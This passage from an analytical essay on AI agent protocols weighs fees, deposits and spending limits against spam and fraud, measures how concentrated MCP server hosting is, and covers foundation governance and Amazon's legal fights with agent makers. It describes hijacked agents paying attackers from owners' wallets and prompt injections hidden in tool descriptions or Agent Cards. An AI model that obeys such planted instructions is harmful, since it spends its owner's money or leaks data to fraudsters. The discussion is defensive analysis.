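| Chance of success (p) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Gain from one success (G) | $20 | $2,000 | $20 |
| Expected gain per message | 0.02 cents | 100 cents | 1 cent |
| Cost of writing | Almost nothing | 0.5 cents | 0.5 cents |
| Profit without a fee | 0.02 cents | 99.5 cents | 0.5 cents |
| Profit with a one-cent fee | −0.98 cents | 98.5 cents | −0.5 cents |

The fee makes the advertisement unprofitable but reduces the attacker's profit from attacking the agent with $2,000 by only 1%. Stopping that attack would take a fee of about $1. A traveller's agent would then have to pay about $30 to request quotes from 30 hotels before booking anything.

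Lowering the agent's spending limit works much better. If the owner has to approve payments to a stranger beyond a total of $20, the attack makes only a small profit, which a fee eliminates. A low fee can therefore deter theft from an agent that has little to lose. It can't protect an agent that holds valuable data or broad permissions, because a spending limit doesn't reduce what those are worth to an attacker.

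The attacker may not pay the fee, because a hijacked agent with a wallet can pay it with its owner's money. Spammers could similarly have used hijacked computers to solve Hashcash puzzles. The owner could easily overlook a one-cent fee. Spending limits help here too, since they cap the number of messages a hijacked agent can buy.

x402 could also make it easier for abusers to collect money. Counterfeiters failed with Bitcoin in 2012 because their customers were people with credit cards. An agent that already pays strangers in digital dollars can pay a fraudster the same way, without a merchant bank that holds back revenue or receives complaints. Facilitators could refuse known fraudsters, but a seller can operate without one. So the same protocol that raises c for abusers may remove a useful source of d.

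### Refundable deposits

With a deposit, the sender puts down money and gets it back unless the recipient reports abuse. IronPort's Bonded Sender, an early email scheme, worked similarly for bulk mailers, who risked losing part of a bond if recipients complained. Laurie and Clayton thought it might help with commercial mailing lists.

If a sender loses a deposit of D with probability q, the expected cost per message is q × D. Suppose recipients report a quarter of attacks and wrongly report 1% of honest messages. A $4 deposit then costs the attacker an average of $1 per message, enough to remove the profit from the $2,000 attack. An honest sender loses an average of 4 cents per message, much less than a $1 fee.

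This advantage depends entirely on whether recipients can tell attacks from honest messages. If they reported both equally often, a deposit would be no better than a fee. An agent has to recognise an attack to report it, and in Palo Alto Networks' tests the victim's user saw only the expected news. Deposits therefore still need something like a filter, though it can run after the conversation, when there is more evidence.

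Recipients might also keep deposits dishonestly. A fake hotel could invite enquiries and report every one as abuse. Giving forfeited money to a charity would remove that temptation, but not the risk of careless or spiteful reports. A neutral company could hear appeals, but it would then become a gatekeeper.

Even a refundable deposit ties up the sender's money until it is returned. The traveller's agent would need $120 to contact 30 hotels at once at $4 each. A large travel company could easily set that aside, but a person with little money might have to contact the hotels one at a time.

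### Senders who can't pay

Buchheit's objection applies to agents too. A charity that wants to ask 10,000 agents about disabled access to their owners' buildings would pay $100 at one cent per message or $10,000 at $1, and it would earn nothing from the answers. A fraudster who expects to make $1.50 per message can afford the $1 fee, so a high price may keep out the charity but not the fraudster.

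Exemptions can reduce the harm. Dwork and Naor's list of frequent correspondents would work for agents, and a recipient could return the fee whenever a message proved welcome. Neither helps a stranger who can't pay in advance. Giving every sender ten free messages would help, but an abuser with 1,000 free identities could send 10,000 messages for free, so the allowance needs some limit on identities.

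Kgomo considers a free stamp that links an agent's message to a person who can stop it or answer for it. A charity could use the stamp without paying, and a fraudster would risk a penalty. But someone would have to check who is responsible for each stamp. Identity checks cost money and give power to whoever runs them, and a simple charge avoids both problems.

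## How concentrated agent infrastructure is, and what that does to safety

A company that checks identities, processes payments or filters requests for many agents can decide which of them get through. Whether any company already has that power depends on how much open agent traffic exists and whose machines carry it. There are few public figures on either, and the most detailed ones cover MCP servers, which offer tools, rather than A2A agents.

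### How much A2A traffic crosses company boundaries

The claim that 5 in 22 AI firms use A2A comes from the caption of the illustration at the top of Rijo's article. The caption doesn't include the firms' names, a source for the count or a definition of "use". A firm might count as a user because its agents answer strangers or talk to one another, or because it sells software that supports the protocol. Readers can't learn much from the figure without knowing which of these was counted.

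The Linux Foundation's count of over 150 "supporting organizations", up from more than 50 in April 2025, has a similar problem, because a company can support a standard without running any agents.

Published Agent Cards are somewhat better evidence, because somebody had to put each one on a domain. *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, a directory on APIs.io, lists 421 providers of online services that have a card at A2A's standard address. Of those cards, 258 (61%) follow version 1.0 of the specification. The total is tiny compared with the 30 million domains in Rob's count of mail servers, and a card doesn't show that its owner receives any requests.

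Downloads suggest that developers use MCP far more than A2A. The website veda.ng reports 328 million downloads of MCP's Python software and 14 million of A2A's, a ratio of about 23 to 1. These figures don't count users, because automated systems download the same package repeatedly, and anyone who installs certain agent kits from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google may download MCP's software without choosing it.

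None of these figures separates requests between companies from requests inside one, the distinction that matters for spam. Eon uses A2A internally, in a system its engineers described for the Agentic AI Foundation, where an assistant called Buzz passes questions to specialist agents. When three of those agents had to run as separate programs, the engineers connected them through A2A instead of designing a custom connection for each. They would choose A2A again, but Eon owns every agent involved and can fix or remove one that misbehaves. Huawei's phone assistant deals with other companies' agents, but only those inside apps on Huawei phones.

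Advertising is a useful place to look for open use of agent protocols because the companies that buy and sell advertising space already trade with each other by computer. Two agent protocols, AAMP and AdCP, compete there. Jochen Schlosser, chief technology officer of the advertising company Adform, said in September 2026 that neither ran at scale (Rijo, 2026, *Neither of ad tech's two AI agent protocols runs at scale*). Companies have a strong reason to adopt one, since Schlosser also estimated that custom connections for deals with the platforms that sell publishers' space take 250 to 350 days of work, compared with 50 on a shared standard.

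A2A's open traffic seems too small for anyone to say who dominates it. Remote MCP servers are easier to study because public catalogues list their addresses.

### Where 76 MCP servers run

Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, tried to connect to 179 MCP servers in June 2025. These included all 29 remote servers listed in the official MCP registry. The other 150 came from Smithery, a company that catalogues and hosts MCP servers. Sohail chose the servers ranked 1 to 50, 201 to 250, and 1,001 to 1,050 by use in Smithery's catalogue, so that the sample would include obscure servers as well as popular ones.

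| | Official registry | Smithery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers tried | 29 | 150 | 179 |
| Reachable within five seconds | 20 | 56 | 76 |
| Of those, required credentials | 10 | 53 | 63 |
| Let anyone list their tools | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Failed later in the connection | 3 | 3 | 6 |

More than half of the listed servers didn't answer, probably because their owners had stopped maintaining them. For the 76 that did, Sohail looked up which company operates the network each server's address belongs to. Cloudflare had 65 of them, or 85.5%. Google, Amazon and another company had three each, and Microsoft and one other had one each.

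Sohail summarised these shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, a measure of concentration that competition authorities use. It is the sum of the squared shares, which is Akiwate and colleagues' score for websites without the small correction that they subtract:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here s₁ is the first company's share as a fraction, s₂ is the second's, and so on. The index is the chance that two servers picked at random, with the same server allowed twice, are on the same network. For Sohail's sample,

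(65 ÷ 76)² + 3 × (3 ÷ 76)² + 2 × (1 ÷ 76)² = 0.736

Cloudflare's share alone contributes 0.731 to the total. (The formula in Sohail's paper includes an extra three-server term, but its total is correct.) Following American antitrust guidelines, Sohail counts anything above 0.25 as highly concentrated, and the total is almost three times that.

Much of the result comes from one company's setup, though. All 56 reachable servers from Smithery's catalogue have addresses on a single domain that Smithery runs, and none of the 20 from the official registry do. Sohail tried five times as many servers from Smithery as from the official registry, so Smithery's choice of network largely determines the total. If all 56 are on Cloudflare's network, then only 9 of the other 20 are, and the index for those 20 is

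(9 ÷ 20)² + 3 × (3 ÷ 20)² + 2 × (1 ÷ 20)² = 0.275

This is still just above the threshold, but 20 servers are too few to rely on. If two of those nine had each been on their own network, the index would have been 0.20.

An address on Cloudflare's network also doesn't prove that the server runs there. A website's owner can direct visitors to Cloudflare, which screens each request and passes it on to a machine somewhere else. A lookup then shows only Cloudflare. Sohail describes Cloudflare as hosting the 65 servers, but the lookups show only that requests reach them through its network. That is enough for Cloudflare to block requests. It is weaker evidence of who holds the servers' data or how hard it would be to leave Cloudflare, since an owner who only uses Cloudflare as a front can keep the same machine and change the address.

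The sample leaves out private and corporate servers, and it is now well over a year old. Sohail warns that the shares may have changed substantially since.

### Why email's index looks so much lower

The same sum for email, using Berezin's shares of popular domains, is about 0.08. At first sight, MCP servers are nine times as concentrated.

But the two numbers measure different things. Berezin counted the company that receives a domain's mail, which usually also filters and stores it. Sohail counted the company whose network a request passes through first. Someone who runs a mail server on a machine rented from Amazon would be independent by Berezin's method but part of Amazon's share by Sohail's. Email's index could be much higher than 0.08 if it were based on networks, and MCP's could be much lower than 0.736 if it were based on who runs each server's software.

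The units also differ, because Berezin counts domains and Sohail counts servers. Google's share of people with mailboxes is far larger than its share of domains, and each server counts once whether it gets ten requests a day or ten million.

Web hosting is a closer comparison, because a remote MCP server is technically a kind of website. Akiwate and colleagues' average concentration score for hosting was 0.143, and Cloudflare was the largest host in nearly every country they studied. Applying their correction would lower Sohail's result to 0.72, or to about 0.23 without Smithery. MCP servers therefore look more concentrated than ordinary websites, though how much more depends heavily on how Smithery is treated. Their owners seem to have chosen Cloudflare for the same reasons other website owners do, long before anyone had to filter much agent spam. The interests view and convenience explain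 that choice better than the abuse view does.

### Who votes at the Agentic AI Foundation

Cloudflare also helps govern the protocols as one of eight Platinum members of the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts MCP and A2A. PYMNTS's *Linux Foundation Says New Organization Brings Open Governance to Agentic AI* lists the other seven as Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

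Platinum membership in the Agentic AI Foundation costs $350,000, according to its membership terms. Members at this tier get a guaranteed seat on the governing board, full voting rights on key decisions, and influence over the budget, strategy and approval of new technical projects. The terms mark the tier as "Not Available", so another company can't get a guaranteed seat just by paying. David Nalley, an executive at Amazon Web Services, has chaired the board since February 2026 (Salivio, 2026, *Agentic AI foundation names David Nalley as Board Chair*).

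The same eight companies also control the Agentic AI Foundation's Technical Committee, where each has one representative as a Platinum member. The committee sets the requirements for new projects and reviews proposals. If engineers built a shared abuse-reporting system for A2A and wanted the foundation to host it, these eight representatives would consider it first.

The committee meets every two weeks, records its meetings and lets anyone attend as an observer. Observers can't vote, but they can see why a proposal failed and take the argument elsewhere. By contrast, M3AAWG, the email industry's anti-abuse forum, keeps its proceedings private.

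Gamba and colleagues say that user organisations and public-interest representatives have no formal standing at the foundation. But Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, has now joined as an Associate Member, along with two universities, two national laboratories and the US Army, according to TechIntelPro's *Agentic AI Foundation Expands to 190 Member Organizations*. Consumer Reports can take part as a member but has none of the eight guaranteed board seats, so Gamba and colleagues' point about who holds power largely stands.

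It is less clear how much this power matters for safety. The eight companies compete with one another, and anyone can write compatible software from the open specification without their approval, so they can't use the foundation to stop a small hotel from running an A2A agent. They could more easily leave features out of the standard. A2A has no standard way to query a registry or report an abuser, and if the foundation never adds one, each large company can offer its own. The foundation has at least set up working groups on "identity and trust" and "security and privacy", the area where A2A has the most gaps.

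A platform also doesn't need any influence over a protocol to keep agents out, as Amazon has shown.

### Amazon, Perplexity and Muse

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. The district court sided with Amazon at first, finding strong evidence that Perplexity's Comet browser had entered customers' password-protected accounts without Amazon's authorisation, according to The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?*. In March 2026 the court issued a preliminary injunction that would have kept Comet's agent out of Amazon accounts while the case continued.

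On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw out the order. The decision depended on how Comet works, which *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes. Comet runs on the customer's computer and requests pages from Amazon as any browser would. When a customer asks the agent to find a product, it takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions on where to click but never contact Amazon's servers.

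The law applies to whoever "accesses" a computer without authorisation. The judges held that the agent is a tool, not a person, and that the customer using it is the one who accesses Amazon. They didn't decide whether Comet is more like an ordinary browser or a hired shopper, which the two companies disputed. They held only that receiving screenshots and sending instructions does not by itself count as entering Amazon's servers.

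The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that filed a brief in the case, later called this the right conclusion both legally and technically. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and described Perplexity's tool as "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On 10 September the court refused Amazon's latest request. It had warned in its August opinion that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

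The ruling is narrow. It concerns a preliminary order, and the case has gone back to the district court. It also concerns an agent running on the customer's own machine. An agent that contacts Amazon from its developer's servers, as many A2A clients would, might count as the developer's own access. The judges also left Amazon free to set terms of service.

Amazon turned to those terms within two weeks. On 21 September it filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). The evening before, it had begun to block Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta declined a request to remove Amazon's shop from Muse. Customers who sent Muse to shop on Amazon saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was violating Amazon's conditions of use.

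Some of Amazon's reasons are about safety. It says that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse can't see passwords because it uses them from secure storage. Another reason is commercial. Agents skip the personalised parts of Amazon's pages, so customers see products that aren't based on their shopping history. Amazon presents this as a loss for the customer, but Amazon also chooses what to promote on those pages.

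Amazon's general stance would let it refuse Muse even if Meta fixed every safety problem on the list, so that Muse announced itself and stored nothing. Amazon spokesperson Lara Hendrickson said that apps that buy from other businesses should respect those businesses' decisions about whether to take part, and compared the relationship to the one between food delivery apps and restaurants. That is a reasonable claim about a shop's rights, but it doesn't depend on whether the agent is dangerous, so this dispute is better evidence for the interests view than for the abuse view. Amazon is protecting both its customers and its position, and nobody outside the company can tell how much each motive counts.

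### Secure defaults

Sohail's data provide the best argument for letting large platforms run agent infrastructure. Of the 56 reachable servers on Smithery's platform, 53 (94.6%) required credentials, compared with 10 of the 20 reachable servers elsewhere (50%). Without the servers whose connections failed, the figures are 53 of 53 and 10 of 17.

The reason is probably Smithery's gateway, which all requests to its servers pass through. Since June 2025, MCP's rules have required hosted servers to use OAuth, a login system that gives a program a limited token instead of its user's password. Smithery built OAuth into the gateway, so its servers had it even if their developers knew nothing about it. Sohail cautions that careful developers may simply prefer Smithery. That could explain a moderate gap, but it is unlikely to explain why none of the 56 servers was open.

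Concentration addresses one of email's worst problems, which was that fixes took years to reach every server. A platform can apply each change in MCP's authentication rules to all its customers in an afternoon, while an owner who set up a server as a weekend project may never hear about it. Most owners will not do security work, so someone has to do it for them, and that is a strong argument for gatekeepers in general.

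The figures overstate the benefit somewhat. A server that offers public information, such as train times, may not need a login, so some of the seven open servers could be open by design. More importantly, a login protects the server from unknown clients but doesn't protect the client from a dishonest server, which can accept a valid token and then return a malicious instruction.

### Cutting off an abuser

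A platform that handles traffic for many agents can also act on what it learns from one of them. Suppose a fraudster targets the booking agents of 1,000 hotels one at a time, and each hotel it cheats has a 5% chance of noticing and reporting the fraud.

| Who blocks the fraudster | Hotels cheated, on average |
|---|---|
| Each hotel, only for itself | 1,000 |
| One company in front of all 1,000, after the first report | 20 |
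| Ten companies in front of 100 hotels each, without sharing reports | About 200 |
| Ten companies that share every report at once | 20 |

If each hotel has a 5% chance of reporting abuse, the first report arrives after 20 hotels on average. Ten gatekeepers that share reports do as well as a single gatekeeper, and ten times better than ten that don't share. The benefit therefore comes from pooling reports, which is easiest when one company is in control. Email's shared blocklists also worked by pooling reports.

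If companies share reports and one report is enough to cut off a sender everywhere, a rival can silence an honest agent with one false complaint. Waiting for five reports reduces that risk but raises the average number of cheated hotels to 100. A single company can set the threshold using its private knowledge of who has complained falsely before, while ten competitors have to agree on a rule and trust one another's customers. The fraudster can also come back under a new name. A company that sees all the traffic is more likely to recognise the same timing and volume, as Li did with Moltbook's bot farm.

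None of this helps if victims don't notice the fraud, as in Palo Alto Networks' tests. If the chance of a report falls from 5% to 0.1%, the fraudster would on average reach about 630 of the 1,000 hotels, even with a single gatekeeper for all of them.

### Failures that happen together

Sohail points out that a fault or a hijacked route on the dominant network would cut agents off from most of the servers in the sample at once.

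Whether that makes an agent less reliable depends on how it uses its tools. Suppose three weather services are each unavailable 1% of the time, and an agent needs only one of them. If they run on separate networks and fail independently, all three are down one time in a million (0.01³). If they share a network and always fail together, all three are down 1% of the time, which is 10,000 times as often. But an agent that needs a map, a payment and a calendar service all at once is more reliable if they share a network, because it then fails 1% of the time instead of about 3%.

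Security failures are worse than outages because they don't end when service returns. Moltbook's open database exposed every agent on the site at once. A thousand independent sites would probably have included some with worse security, but nobody could have taken over all of them through one mistake. Similarly, a flaw in Smithery's login gateway could expose every server behind it, including those whose owners would have been more careful on their own.

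The platform is still likely to be safer for a careless owner, but it is a much better target than any single owner for an attacker who wants to control as many agents as possible. Concentration therefore tends to make losses rarer but larger.

### Honest agents that can't get in

A gatekeeper's mistakes harm people who are not its customers. If a platform's filter blocks a legitimate agent from a new company, the platform's customers rarely find out what they missed, and the company may not learn why its agent was blocked. Small mail operators already have this problem when Google and Microsoft filter their mail.

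Suppose a platform receives requests from 10,000 new agents a month, 500 of them abusive, and its filter catches 95% of the abusive agents but wrongly blocks 2% of the honest ones. It blocks 475 abusive agents and 190 honest ones, so more than a quarter of the agents it blocks are honest. If that platform dominates the market, those 190 lose access to most potential customers. If there are five platforms that screen agents separately, most of the 190 could still find customers on another platform, but more of the abusive agents could also get through somewhere.

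Amazon and Meta are large enough to argue in the press and in court, but a two-person company whose agent received the same notice could hardly do either. Platforms, like mail providers, could hear appeals without making their gateways less secure, so this harm comes more from how companies choose to use their position than from the position itself.

### What a login hides from inspectors

Sohail wanted to know who could reach the servers and whether they were safe to use. The danger is tool poisoning, in which an operator hides a prompt injection in a server's tool descriptions, much as an attacker can hide one in an Agent Card.

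A public scanner called AgentSeal can check descriptions for such instructions, but only if it can access them. Of the 76 reachable servers, 63 (82.9%) required credentials first, and six others failed to connect properly. The remaining seven, which had an average of about seven tools each, all passed.

This is reassuring about those seven servers, but tells us almost nothing about the others. Even if a third of all servers were poisoned, a random sample of seven would contain none about 6% of the time. Sohail had planned to train a program to predict which servers were dangerous from their catalogue entries and other outward signs, so that people could avoid them without a scan. Without dangerous examples, the program could only learn to label every server safe.

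The login that protects servers from strangers also keeps out researchers who want to warn those servers' users. Smithery can look behind its own gateway, and may do so carefully, but outsiders have to take its word for the safety of about three-quarters of the sample. The most serious argument against relying on gatekeepers for safety is that if a platform missed a whole class of attacks, or overlooked them in a profitable customer, no one else would be well placed to find out. Email's private filters raise the same worry, but recipients can at least open the junk folder and see some of the mistakes.

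The 82.9% refers to servers closed to *anonymous* scanning. A researcher who signs up for an account may be able to read the same descriptions, though this would take some time for each server and perhaps require the platform's permission. A platform could remove much of this obstacle while keeping the login.

Sohail suggests that each server submit its tool descriptions to a public log that nobody can edit without detection, similar to the logs that record websites' security certificates. Anyone could scan the log. When an agent logged in to a server, it would compute a fingerprint of the descriptions it received and compare it with the one in the log, so an operator couldn't show inspectors a clean version and clients a poisoned one. A registry could also display when someone last scanned each server.

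Nobody has tested the proposal, and Sohail presents it only as a direction for design. The published records would show what a server advertises but not what it returns after an agent calls a tool, so a dishonest operator could put the malicious instruction in the returned output instead. Some owners would also object to publishing descriptions of private tools. Still, the records would let independent researchers check part of a platform's work while the platform kept its secure defaults, and Smithery or Cloudflare could begin publishing them without waiting for a change to MCP.
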